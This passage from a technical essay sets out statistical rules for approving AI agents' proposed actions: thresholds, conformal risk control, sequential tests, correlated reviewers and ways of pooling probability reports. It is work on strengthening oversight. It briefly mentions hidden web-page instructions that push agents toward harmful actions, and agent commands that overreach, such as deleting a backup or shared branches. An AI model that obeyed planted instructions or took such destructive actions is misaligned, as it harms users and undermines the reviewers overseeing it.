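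The formula depends on the shape of the curves, so it is safer to count how often the reviewer gives each rating to planted test actions and to actions known to be acceptable. The ratings can't be read as probabilities, because people can rate faulty work highly, as they did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The frequency of the highest ratings is also the hardest to measure, because a reviewer like this one would give a 5 to only about 2 of 80 planted actions.

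Inattention limits how much evidence any rating can provide. If the reviewer gives a 5 without reading on one prompt in ten, at least 10% of unacceptable actions get a 5. The likelihood ratio for a 5 then can't exceed 10, and the odds that the action is acceptable can't exceed 490 to 1. At K = 500, no rating from that reviewer would be enough.

### Limiting false acceptances instead of pricing them

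An organisation that can't agree on K or doesn't know the base rate can instead set a maximum for b, the probability that an unacceptable action passes, and let through as many acceptable actions as that limit allows. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* gives the general result for unknown prior probabilities. The best rule still compares the likelihood ratio with a cut-off, but the limit on b determines the cut-off. If some responses fall exactly on the cut-off, the rule may have to choose among them at random to reach the limit exactly.

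With a limit of 5%, the threshold in the running example is 1.64. Of the 1,000 actions, the rule lets through one that is unacceptable and refuses 427 that are acceptable. With a limit of 10%, the threshold is 1.28, and the rule lets through two unacceptable actions and refuses 294 acceptable ones.

When the reviewer answers only yes or no, the random part of the rule is unavoidable. This reviewer approves 30% of unacceptable actions, so to meet a 10% limit the rule would have to run only one in three approved actions, chosen at random. Only 30% of the acceptable actions would then run, compared with 70% under a continuous rating. Few users would tolerate the rule randomly blocking commands they had just approved, so a limit on b is mainly practical when the rule can use graded ratings or several answers.

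A limit on the share of harmful actions that are approved works well when an attacker can change the base rate. For example, instructions hidden in web pages can make an agent propose far more harmful actions than it did during testing, and a threshold based on the old base rate would then be too low. A limit also suits harms that fall on outsiders, which the organisation should not weigh against its own delays. An auditor can check compliance using only planted harmful actions. Weighing the losses from wrong approvals against those from wrong refusals is better when both fall on the same team and can be counted in the same unit, such as hours of lost work.

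Under a fixed limit on b, the number of false acceptances still rises with the base rate. At 5%, the running example has 1 per 1,000 actions, but the agent with a 20% base rate has 10. A limit on b also implies a value of K, as every threshold does. At a base rate of 2%, a threshold of 1.64 makes sense only if a false acceptance is about 187 times as bad as a false rejection. At 20%, the implied ratio is about 15. Calculating this ratio is a good way to check a limit that somebody picked because it was a round number.

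### What a noisier reviewer does to the same rule

A reviewer's impressions can become noisier when the reviewer is tired or when new tools produce commands they understand less well. Suppose the noise doubles while the average impression of each kind of action stays the same, so that d′ falls from 1.81 to 0.90. The effect depends on whether the written threshold stays where it was or somebody adjusts it to keep the share of approved actions constant, perhaps because the team has a quota or because the reviewer is used to approving about nine actions in ten.

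| | False acceptances | Acceptable actions refused | Unacceptable share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise, threshold 0.52 | 6.0 | 98 | 0.7% |
| Double noise, same threshold | 7.9 | 256 | 1.1% |
| Double noise, same approval rate | 12.7 | 105 | 1.4% |

A stable approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are as careful as they used to be. If they become less careful while the threshold stays fixed, most of the harm comes from wrong refusals, and the approval rate drops from 89% to 73%, which anyone watching the log would notice. But if the threshold is adjusted to keep the approval rate at 89%, false acceptances double and the log looks the same as before.

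A fixed threshold gives less protection against increased noise when it is strict. At a threshold of 2.0, doubling the noise raises false acceptances from 0.5 to 3.2, while refusals of good actions fall slightly, from 565 to 528.

Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove general versions of these comparisons. In their model, the evaluator sees each candidate's true value plus an error and selects every candidate who appears to be above a threshold. They model a noisier evaluator by multiplying the same errors by a larger number. If the share selected stays fixed, less noise makes the selected group at least as good at every quality standard, however the errors relate to the true values. If the threshold stays fixed, the total loss from wrong selections and wrong refusals never falls as noise rises, where each mistake is weighted by the distance between the candidate's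 true value and the threshold.

Noise can still raise the average value of the selected group. Lu and Smits show that, if values and errors are normal and independent, adding some noise does this whenever a noise-free evaluator would select more than about 79.95% of candidates. If that evaluator would select 85%, then by their formulas, the selected group's average value without noise is 0.274 standard deviations above the average of all candidates. As noise increases, this figure peaks at 0.284, when the standard deviation of the errors is about 72% of that of the true values and the selection rate has fallen to 80%. The average rises because the noisier evaluator rejects many candidates that were good enough to select but below the selected group's average.

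The effect is small, and harms from agents are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. But users of Claude Code approve well over 80% of its permission prompts, a range where the average can mislead. An organisation that scores only the actions that ran, for example by usefulness, could see a slight improvement while its reviewers got worse. Scoring a sample of refused actions as well would reveal the loss.

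Resetting the threshold offsets little of the added cost of noise. At K = 50, doubling the noise moves the best threshold only from 0.91 to 0.95, while the cost rises from 363 to 645. At K = 500, doubling the noise raises the lowest achievable cost from 779 to 976. That is only 4 units better than refusing everything, so the reviewer's ratings are almost useless for actions that dangerous.

### Why a threshold chosen on past data can miss its target

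The calculations so far assume that the reviewer's curves are known. In practice, someone collects ratings on a sample of planted actions and picks the threshold that looks right on that sample. Suppose the organisation wants at most 5% of unacceptable actions to run, and has ratings on a fine scale for 80 planted unacceptable actions. The obvious method is to set the lowest threshold that lets no more than 4 of the 80 pass.

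If future unacceptable actions resemble the planted ones, a threshold chosen this way will let through 6.2% of them on average and exceed the 5% target about 63% of the time. The search lowers the threshold until letting through one more planted action would break the limit, so if the planted actions happen to be easier to reject than future ones, the threshold is likely to be too low.

Conformal risk control corrects the average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, in effect add one imaginary item to the sample and assume the worst about it. For planted actions, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

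(number that pass + 1) / (number planted + 1) ≤ target

With 80 planted actions and a 5% target, at most 3 may pass, because 4/81 is 4.9%. A 1% target needs at least 99 planted actions. With fewer, the method uses its most cautious setting, which here is to run no actions.

The guarantee is that the probability of the next unacceptable action passing is at most 5%, averaged over all the samples the organisation might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the average covers both the calibration data and the new case. The one threshold the organisation gets can therefore have a true rate above 5%. With 3 of 80 allowed to pass, this will happen about 43% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show the same kind of variation in a medical task, marking growths in images of the gut with a target of missing at most 10% of the growths' pixels. Over 1,000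 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were over the target.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, and its guarantee applies to the chosen threshold itself.

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the data.
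2. For the strictest, calculate how probable it is that so few planted actions would pass if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
3. If that probability is at most δ, often 5% or 10%, accept the threshold and test the next one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The chosen threshold meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ. When there are few planted actions, this guarantee requires a stricter threshold, which refuses more acceptable actions. With 80 planted actions and both the target and δ at 5%, a threshold qualifies only if none of the 80 passes. If the true pass rate were 5%, the chance of none passing would be 1.7%, but the chance of at most one passing would be 8.6%, which exceeds the 5% allowed by δ. In the running example, a threshold strict enough to stop all 80 would typically refuse around 70% of acceptable actions. With 320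 planted actions, up to 9 may pass, and the threshold would refuse a little over half of acceptable actions. If the organisation knew the curves exactly, it would refuse 44%.

The two methods also differ in which targets they can handle. Conformal risk control requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any item. The pass rate of unacceptable actions meets this condition, but the unacceptable share of the actions that run does not. If 2 of 400 actions that run are unacceptable and a stricter threshold removes 200 acceptable ones, the share rises from 0.5% to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount when the condition fails. Learn then Test does not require the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee on the average loss to losses that can rise and fall as the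 threshold increases. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses a related problem, where the setting changes the mix of actions a system takes. Approval rules can also have this effect, because an agent that gets more refusals will propose different actions.

Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample. Conformal risk control requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and Learn then Test requires them to be independent draws from one distribution. Either assumption fails if planted actions are easier to spot than real ones or if the reviewer's attention fades. The formal guarantee then covers only actions like the planted ones, judged by a reviewer who is as attentive as during the test.

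### How often chosen thresholds fail in practice

No published study has tested these methods on human approvals of agents' actions at scale. The closest evidence is Brom's October 2026 audit of "typed decision models", which read a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Software acts on the most probable option if its probability clears a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. The probability serves as a graded rating, though a machine produces it.

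Brom compared Jev, which its vendor offers only over the internet, with five versions of Laya, whose weights are public. The main data were 2,000 Portuguese and 2,000 English requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible meanings. The target was a minimum accuracy, usually 95% or 99%, on the cases the software decided alone.

Brom drew thousands of calibration samples from each set of requests, chose a threshold on each sample and checked it against the whole set. A method failed an evaluation if its thresholds missed the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples. The simple method, which takes the lowest threshold that met the target on the sample, failed in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test failed in none. Where the target was hard enough to matter, the simple method missed it in 39% to 53% of samples in the main comparison. Brom labels the result exploratory, and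 many of the 190 evaluations reuse the same models in different languages, so they are far from independent. The result does agree with the theory and with two earlier studies that Brom cites.

Learn then Test was more reliable but decided fewer requests, and the size of the difference varied a great deal. For Jev in Portuguese with a 95% target, the simple method decided 993 of every 1,000 requests and Learn then Test decided 974. With a 99% target, they decided 848 and 338. The true accuracy was close to 99%, so a sample of 1,000 was too small to prove that most of the thresholds met that target.

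The harder case will usually apply to approval rules. In the running example, 98% of actions are acceptable before review, so running every action would already meet a promise that 95% of the actions that run will be acceptable. A useful promise would be 99.5% or higher. Under a closely related method that Brom tested, proving 99.5% requires at least 597 accepted cases with known answers and no errors among them.

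The audit also shows that applying the Bayes threshold to inaccurate probabilities can be worse than having a person review every request. Brom measured costs in units of one human review, so reviewing everything would cost 1 per request. If a wrong action costs ten reviews, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9. Jev's probabilities were fairly accurate, and this threshold cost 0.248 per request, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to the data. One version of Laya was overconfident and cost 0.99, hardly better than reviewing everything. When a wrong action cost a hundred reviews, the same version cost 3.04 per request. Rescaling its probabilities to match its past accuracy reduced that to 1.28, still more than reviewing everything.

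The guarantees weakened when the inputs changed. Brom checked six of the thresholds on fresh requests from the same dataset, and the Learn then Test guarantee failed in two of the six cases. In one of those two, the model's accuracy had dropped by only one percentage point. When Jev's threshold was set on English requests, its 95% guarantee held in 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Jev was correct on 96.2% of the English requests it decided alone, 1.2 points above the guaranteed level, and the guarantee failed wherever accuracy dropped by at least that much. Ordinary typing errors broke the guarantee in 9 of 12 tests.

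An organisation can measure the same margin for its own rule by subtracting the target from the observed accuracy among approved actions. If the margin is one point, any change that lowers that accuracy by one point, such as a new tool or a redesigned prompt, eliminates the margin.

Choosing a new threshold at regular intervals helped more than anything else Brom tried. In simulated streams where new kinds of request appeared partway through, accuracy with a fixed threshold was below the target in 94% of the later blocks of 500 requests. Running Learn then Test again for every block cut this to 37%, but required about 300 human labels per 1,000 requests. The equivalent for approvals is to keep planting new actions and to choose a new threshold whenever the agent, its tools or the reviewers change.

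## Collecting more than one approval before acting

A second approval can justify running an action when one is not enough. In the running example at K = 200, a single yes leaves the odds that an action is acceptable at 147 to 1, which is too low to justify running it. If a second reviewer with the same error rates also says yes, and errs independently of the first, the odds rise to 441 to 1. Running only the actions that both approve then gives a loss of 546 units per 1,000 actions, compared with 980 for refusing everything.

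With several reviewers, the rule also has to cover how to handle disagreement and when to stop asking. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for factory quality control.

### A running score

The test keeps a score for each proposed action, which goes up with every approval and down with every refusal.

1. Choose a target for each error: α, the share of unacceptable actions that may run, and β, the share of acceptable actions that the rule may refuse.
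2. Set the upper bound at ln((1 − β) / α) and the lower bound at ln(β / (1 − α)).
3. Start the score at zero. For an approval, add ln(a / b). For a refusal, add ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)), which is negative.
4. Run the action if the score reaches the upper bound, refuse it if the score reaches the lower bound, and otherwise ask for another response.

The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of all the responses so far. The logarithm lets the rule add the evidence from each response instead of multiplying it.

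Suppose the organisation aims for 1% false acceptance and 5% false rejection. The upper bound is ln(95), or 4.55, and the lower bound is ln(0.05 / 0.99), or −2.99. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an approval adds 1.10 and a refusal subtracts 1.95. Five straight approvals bring the score to 5.49, so the action runs. Two straight refusals bring it to −3.89, so the rule rejects the action. One refusal cancels nearly two approvals, but an action with one refusal can still run after six approvals, with a score of 4.65.

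Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, shows why these bounds control the errors. Any series of responses that ends in acceptance is at least 95 times as probable for an acceptable action as for an unacceptable one, so even if every acceptable action were accepted, at most 1 in 95 unacceptable actions would be. The same argument at the lower bound limits false rejections to about 5%.

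The expected number of responses is roughly the average final score divided by the average change per response. For an acceptable action, the score rises by an average of 0.79 per response and ends at about 4.18 on average, so a decision takes about 5.3 responses. For an unacceptable action, the score falls by an average of 1.03 per response and ends at about −2.91 on average, so a decision takes about 2.8 responses.

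These estimates ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last response carries the score past a bound. Overshoot matters here because the steps are large. When every possible series of responses is counted, the test takes an average of 6.3 responses for acceptable actions and 3.9 for unacceptable ones. The extra responses also bring the error rates below their targets, to 0.6% for false acceptance and 1.9% for false rejection.

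Moving the bounds changes both the errors and the delay. The figures below are exact for this reviewer.

| Targets (false acceptance, false rejection) | Straight approvals to run | Straight refusals to stop | Actual false acceptance | Actual false rejection | Average responses, acceptable | Average responses, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 3 | 2 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
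| 1%, 5% | 5 | 2 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 1%, 1% | 5 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.1%, 5% | 7 | 2 | 0.05% | 1.9% | 9.4 | 3.9 |

Moving from the first row to the last cuts false acceptances by a factor of about 70 and a little more than doubles the number of responses for an acceptable action. The bound depends on the logarithm of the target, so each tenfold reduction in false acceptances raises the required score by about 2.3, or roughly two approvals.

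Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer responses on average, whether the action is acceptable or not. A single action can still need many more than the average. In the 1%, 5% test, about 4% of acceptable actions are still undecided after ten responses. If the organisation stops at ten and refuses any action still undecided, false rejections rise from 1.9% to 6.2%, while false acceptances barely change.

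The test is sensitive to errors in b. If reviewers approve 40% of unacceptable actions but the organisation calculates the scores using 30%, the 1%, 5% test lets through about 3% of unacceptable actions instead of 0.6%. An estimate of b based on 80 planted test actions can easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that a and b stay constant, but they would change as a reviewer tires.

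The test is impractical when the reviewer barely distinguishes good actions from bad. With the composite figures from Anthropic's data, a = 0.97 and b = 0.864, each approval adds only 0.12 to the log-likelihood ratio, so an action needs 40 straight approvals to run. Graded ratings can shorten the test, because two ratings of 5 on the scale in the previous section have a combined likelihood ratio of about 346, above the required 95.

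### Fixed numbers of approvals

Most organisations would find it simpler to require a fixed number of approvals, such as two out of three. The next table compares several such rules on the 1,000 actions, assuming independent reviewers. Its error totals count each false acceptance as 50 false rejections and leave out the reviewers' time.

| Rule | False acceptances | Acceptable actions refused | Responses used | Cost at K = 50 |
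|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 6.0 | 98 | 1,000 | 398 |
| Two of two | 1.8 | 186 | 1,888 | 276 |
| Two of three | 4.3 | 27 | 2,185 | 243 |
| Three of five | 3.3 | 8 | 3,330 | 171 |
| Four of five | 0.6 | 80 | 4,225 | 111 |
| Sequential, 5% and 5% | 0.7 | 18 | 4,057 | 52 |
| Sequential, 1% and 5% | 0.1 | 19 | 6,280 | 24 |

The response counts apply when collection stops as soon as further answers can't change the result. Coad calls this a curtailed test, and it leads to the same decisions as collecting every answer. A two-of-three rule, for example, needs a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. Similarly, in many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third often settles disagreements.

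Requiring approval from both of two reviewers stops most of the bad actions that a single reviewer would approve, but it nearly doubles the number of good actions refused. Requiring approval from two of three greatly reduces wrong refusals but only modestly reduces wrong approvals, since two careless reviewers can outvote one who correctly refuses.

Majority voting suits this reviewer poorly because it gives a yes and a no equal weight. When three reviewers approve an action and two refuse it, the combined likelihood ratio is 3³ / 7², or 0.55. The action is then more likely to be unacceptable than an unreviewed one, but a three-of-five rule lets it run. Four approvals and one refusal give a ratio of 11.6, so at K = 50, a four-of-five rule is better.

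The sequential test with 5% targets uses slightly fewer responses than the four-of-five rule and has about the same number of false acceptances. It refuses only 18 good actions, compared with 80, because more of its responses are collected on doubtful cases.

Moving from one approval to the 5% sequential test reduces the loss by 346 units but takes 3,057 extra responses, so it is worthwhile if collecting a response causes less than about one ninth of the loss from a false rejection. Moving from the 5% test to the 1% test reduces the loss by another 28 units but takes about 2,200 more responses, so it is worthwhile only if that fraction is below about one eightieth. An organisation might reasonably reserve the 1% test for actions with a much higher K.

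Sequential review also adds delay, because each request waits for the previous answer. At ten minutes per response, an acceptable action in the 1% test would wait about an hour. Sending the first five requests at once would let 59% of acceptable actions run after ten minutes, but some bad actions would get more reviews than they needed. Coad calls designs that collect responses in batches "group sequential."

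### When more reviewers help

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, makes precise the idea that groups decide better than individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

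Requiring a majority of reviewers to approve can let through more unacceptable actions than relying on one reviewer, even if each reviewer is right more than half the time overall. When 2% of actions are unacceptable, the composite reviewer from Anthropic's data judges 95% of all actions correctly but only 13.6% of unacceptable ones. If three such reviewers made errors independently, a majority would approve 95% of unacceptable actions, compared with 86% for one reviewer.

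A later version of the theorem avoids this by requiring voters to be right more than half the time in each situation. For approvals, this means a must be above 0.5 and b below 0.5. The reviewer in the running example meets both conditions, but adding reviewers to a majority vote reduces mistaken approvals slowly. One reviewer approves 30% of unacceptable actions, a majority of five approves 16%, and a majority of 21 still approves 2.6%.

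Reviewers may also differ in skill. According to the encyclopedia, adding less competent voters can make a majority less reliable. The sequential test handles this more easily because it can use separate values of a and b for each reviewer and give a weaker reviewer's yes a smaller score.

Independence is hard to achieve, because reviewers who never talk to one another and vote in secret can still make the same mistakes if the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. The agent's own summary is an obvious shared influence on approvals. If it doesn't mention that a command deletes a backup, everyone who relies on it is likely to approve.

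In the earlier example of hidden uploads, each reviewer approves 90% of the 10 hidden bad actions and 30% of the 10 visible ones. As more reviewers vote, the majority becomes almost certain to refuse the visible bad actions and almost certain to approve the hidden ones, so the catch rate approaches 50% but never exceeds it.

This follows the pattern of a newer jury theorem by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. They allow for cases where the evidence misleads everyone and assume only that voters tend to be right more often than wrong. Majority votes are still more accurate in larger groups, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases where the evidence points the right way, plus half the share where it is neutral.

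### Asking the same person twice

A second request to the same reviewer can correct a lapse, but it does little for an action that the reviewer read and misunderstood.

Suppose a quarter of unacceptable actions look harmless to one reviewer, who always approves them, and that the reviewer approves one in fifteen of the rest by accident. Overall, b is still 0.3. This reviewer would approve 25.3% of unacceptable actions twice, compared with 9% if the answers were independent, and nearly all of those would be actions that look harmless. Five straight approvals would satisfy the 1% sequential test, yet about 25% of unacceptable actions would get them.

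The same calculation applies to several people who share a blind spot. To measure the problem, an organisation can give each reviewer the same planted test actions and check how often their wrong approvals coincide. If two reviewers each approve 30% of the actions, both would approve 9% if their errors were independent. If both approve a much higher share, the score gives the second approval too much weight.

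### The effective number of reviewers

Researchers often summarise shared errors with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when reviewers err independently and 1 when they always err together. The effective number of reviewers is then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number is the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would vary as much as that of the n real ones. The formula assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. With five reviewers and ρ = 0.4, the effective number is 1.9. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent reviewers. For the person asked repeatedly in the last example, ρ is 0.78, so five answers are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

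The recent measurements come mostly from language models that judge text, where researchers can run large panels cheaply.

| Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

*RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges in a pool of 13. Correlations that high would limit the pool to the equivalent of 1.4 to 2 independent judges, however many were added.

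The effective number is an average and may not show how often everyone is wrong at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Requiring unanimous approval from nine such reviewers would still have let those 51 through.

Choosing more varied reviewers helps to some extent. In *SynthAVE*, which used judge models to check product labels, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Rewording the prompt for a model already on the panel added little. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

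People's errors may be more or less correlated than language models' errors. In Yan's experiment, approval rates varied enough across the seven overreach actions to imply, as a rough estimate, a correlation of at least about 0.17 between any two participants' answers. However, almost all of that correlation comes from the airport call, which was arguably acceptable, so the estimate may partly reflect the standard chosen for overreach rather than shared mistakes.

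Correlation can make the sequential test's upper bound unreachable. A rough correction is to count n straight approvals as only the effective number of independent ones. The running example needs the equivalent of 4.15 independent approvals to reach the upper bound of 4.55. At ρ = 0.206, that would take 23 straight approvals instead of five, and above about ρ = 0.24, no number would be enough. The correction is rough because the formula describes the variability of an average, not the strength of a unanimous vote. Still, an organisation that finds correlations this high should give reviewers different information before it recruits more of them.

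For false acceptances, the relevant correlation is among reviewers' answers to unacceptable actions. When 98% of actions are acceptable, a correlation calculated from the whole approval log mostly reflects agreement about good actions and is little help in judging whether reviewers miss the same bad ones.

### Combining two probability reports

Some reviewers, and most automatic checkers, can estimate the probability that an action is acceptable. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out how to combine two such estimates. Its main conclusion is that the right formula depends on what the numbers mean and how the sources are related, so no formula is best in general.

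If the reports rest on independent evidence and start from the same prior probability, the rule should multiply the odds and divide once by the prior odds:

combined odds = odds from report 1 × odds from report 2 / prior odds

With a prior of one half (prior odds of 1), two reports of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while averaging them gives 0.8. The average is too cautious because it does not count the second report as new evidence.

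Leaving out the division counts the prior twice, which is a serious mistake when most actions are acceptable. In the running example, each reviewer who says yes could correctly report odds of 147 to 1. Multiplying the two reports gives 21,609 to 1, but both reports already include the prior odds of 49 to 1. Dividing by 49 once gives the correct odds, 441 to 1. At K = 1,000, the action would run with odds of 21,609 to 1 but not with odds of 441 to 1.

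If both reviewers saw exactly the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and the combined odds should stay at 147 to 1. A geometric average of the two odds gives this result. Partly shared evidence is harder to handle. Tammet and colleagues simulated a case in which each report used one observation that both sources had and one that only its own source had. They tried scaling the two reports by many common weights, and none of them avoided a loss in accuracy. The right adjustment depends on which evidence the sources share in each case, so a record of what each reviewer looked at is more useful than a general discount for correlation.

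Averaging is correct when the two reports describe alternative possibilities. In the "clean up old branches" incident, one reviewer might assume the user meant only local branches and report 0.95, while another assumes the shared server and reports 0.3. If both readings are equally likely, the probability that the action is acceptable is the average, 0.625. Multiplying the odds would give 0.89, which is too high because it treats answers to two different questions as evidence about the same question. Asking the user which branches they meant would be better than either calculation.

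The choice of formula matters most for strict thresholds. Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging, geometric averaging and multiplying the odds all lead to the same decision when the threshold is one half, so testing accuracy at that threshold can't show which formula is better. Approval rules usually require a probability much closer to 1, where the formulas often lead to different decisions. One simulation counted releasing a faulty answer as a loss of 1 and a human review as a loss of 0.2. Multiplying the odds was correct in that simulation, and averaging instead raised the avoidable loss per case from 0.165 to 0.182.

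These results come from mathematics and simulations in which the relationship between the two sources is known. Tammet and colleagues do not study how to discover that relationship from data, which is the main difficulty in practice.

### Reviewers who share what they find

The rules so far combine answers that reviewers give separately, but reviewers could also talk to one another. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, model a group in which each member keeps gathering evidence, repeatedly blends it with their neighbours' evidence, and decides when their own total crosses an upper or lower threshold. For a single person, the model is a continuous version of Wald's test.

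When thresholds are high, a member of a group that shares evidence takes about as long to decide as someone working alone with the same threshold, but the error rate falls exponentially with the size of the group. If one person would be wrong 1% of the time, two sharing evidence would be wrong about 0.01% of the time. The group could instead lower its thresholds and decide sooner, with the same error rate as one person working alone.

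A member's position in the network also affects speed and accuracy. Better-connected members can decide sooner when everyone has to meet the same error rate, because their totals are closer to what the whole group knows. If everyone uses the same threshold instead, these members take slightly longer and make fewer mistakes. In this model, the best person to give a team's final approval is whoever hears most directly from the other reviewers.

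The exponential improvement depends on the noise in each member's evidence being independent. Reviewers who all read the same summary would have only one piece of evidence between them, and discussing it would not add more. The model also assumes that members are equally good at gathering evidence and pass on what they know without distortion. Srivastava and Leonard tested the model in simulations, not on people, so it gives a reason to try discussion among reviewers but no estimate of how much a real team would gain.

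Discussion also changes how the rule should count the answers. According to the encyclopedia, deliberation gives each member more sources to draw on but makes their judgements more alike. If two reviewers talk first and then both approve, their answers may reflect nearly the same evidence, so the rule should give the pair little more weight than one well-informed reviewer. Recording each reviewer's answer before the discussion preserves their independent judgements and shows whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

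## Choosing among several proposed actions

Agents sometimes propose several ways to do the same job. The rule then has to pick one, as well as decide whether anything should run at all. Suppose an agent proposes five ways to free up disk space, and only one of them, clearing a cache, is acceptable. The rule could work in any of these ways:

1. *First approved*: the reviewer looks at the proposals in random order, and the first to reach the threshold runs.
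2. *Highest-rated*: the reviewer rates all five, and the one with the highest rating runs.
3. *Highest-rated above a threshold*: the reviewer rates all five, and the top one runs only if it reaches the threshold.

The table applies these rules to the reviewer in the running example, for whom a threshold of 0.52 matches an ordinary yes.

| Rule | Threshold | Acceptable action runs | Unacceptable action runs | Average responses | Unacceptable action runs if all five are unacceptable |
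|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approved | 0.52 | 50% | 48% | 2.1 | 83% |
| First approved | 1.0 | 58% | 32% | 2.7 | 58% |
| First approved | 1.5 | 54% | 17% | 3.4 | 29% |
| First approved | 2.0 | 40% | 7% | 4.0 | 11% |
| Highest-rated | none | 74% | 26% | 5 | 100% |
| Highest-rated above a threshold | 0.52 | 73% | 25% | 5 | 83% |
| Highest-rated above a threshold | 1.0 | 69% | 21% | 5 | 58% |
| Highest-rated above a threshold | 1.5 | 58% | 13% | 5 | 29% |
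| Highest-rated above a threshold | 2.0 | 41% | 6% | 5 | 11% |

When the list includes an acceptable action, running an unacceptable one is both a false acceptance and a wrong selection, and running nothing is a false rejection.

Running the first approved proposal is quick but risky at a low threshold, because the reviewer may approve any of four unacceptable actions before reaching the acceptable one. Raising the threshold from 0.52 to 1.0 makes the acceptable action more likely to run, because the reviewer approves fewer unacceptable actions first. Above 1.0, the reviewer rejects the acceptable action too often for a higher threshold to help.

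At a threshold of 0.52, rating all five proposals instead of stopping at the first approval roughly halves the wrong selections but requires about three more responses. At a threshold of 2.0, the extra responses make almost no difference because two proposals rarely both reach that rating. An organisation with a strict threshold can therefore stop at the first approval and lose little.

Always running the highest-rated action, with no threshold, gives the best chance of running an acceptable one, but it means an action runs even if none is acceptable. This rule suits only lists that are sure to contain an acceptable option, such as "do nothing and ask the user".

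A single rating also combines safety and usefulness, as in the earlier example of the deleted backup. Asking for separate ratings of acceptability and usefulness lets the rule reject proposals below the acceptability threshold and rank the rest by usefulness.

### A margin over the runner-up

If at most one proposal can be acceptable, a strong runner-up is evidence against the leader. Let L be the likelihood ratio of each proposal's rating, N the number of proposals, and q the probability, before anyone reviews them, that none is acceptable. If the proposals start out equally likely to be the acceptable one, Bayes' theorem gives

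probability that the leader is acceptable = L of leader / (sum of all L + N × q / (1 − q))

On the five-point scale used earlier, a rating of 5 has a likelihood ratio of 18.6, a 4 has 4.5 and a 1 has 0.14. Suppose exactly one of the five proposals is certain to be acceptable, so q is zero. If the leader gets a 5 and the others all get a 1, the leader is 97% likely to be the acceptable one. That probability drops to 79% if one of the others gets a 4 instead, and to 49% if one of them gets a 5. A rule based only on the leader's rating would treat all three cases alike.

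The term with q acts as a threshold. If half of all such lists contain nothing acceptable, a top action that scores 5 while the other four score 1 is only 77% likely to be acceptable.

With a continuous scale, the odds that the leader rather than the runner-up is acceptable are exp(d′ × margin). Odds of 19 to 1 require a margin of 1.63, which is nearly as large as d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves.

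The argument for a margin fails when several proposals can be acceptable at once. For example, clearing a cache and deleting old logs may both be fine, so high ratings for both are no reason to doubt either. A margin makes most sense when the proposals reflect different readings of an instruction, as in the "clean up old branches" incident.

A rule can also respond to a near tie by collecting more answers. The two-hypothesis sequential test in the previous section extends to several proposals. If at most one of five proposals is acceptable, the test has six hypotheses, one for each proposal and one for "none of them".

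1. Give each hypothesis a starting weight. If half of such lists contain nothing acceptable, "none" gets 5 and each proposal gets 1.
2. After each response about a proposal, multiply that proposal's weight by 3 for a yes or by 1/7 for a no.
3. Divide each weight by the total to get a probability. Run a proposal when its probability reaches 95%, refuse the whole list when "none" reaches 95%, and otherwise ask for another response.

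Five approvals in a row for one proposal raise the probability that it is acceptable to 96%, even if nobody has reviewed the others. Nine refusals in a row, spread evenly over the list, raise the probability that none is acceptable to 96%. If the starting weights and error rates are right and reviewers err independently, at most 5% of the actions that run will be unacceptable. The optimality result for two hypotheses does not apply here, because the rule must also specify which proposal to ask about next. Asking about the proposal with the highest current probability is a reasonable default.

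### When no proposal is acceptable

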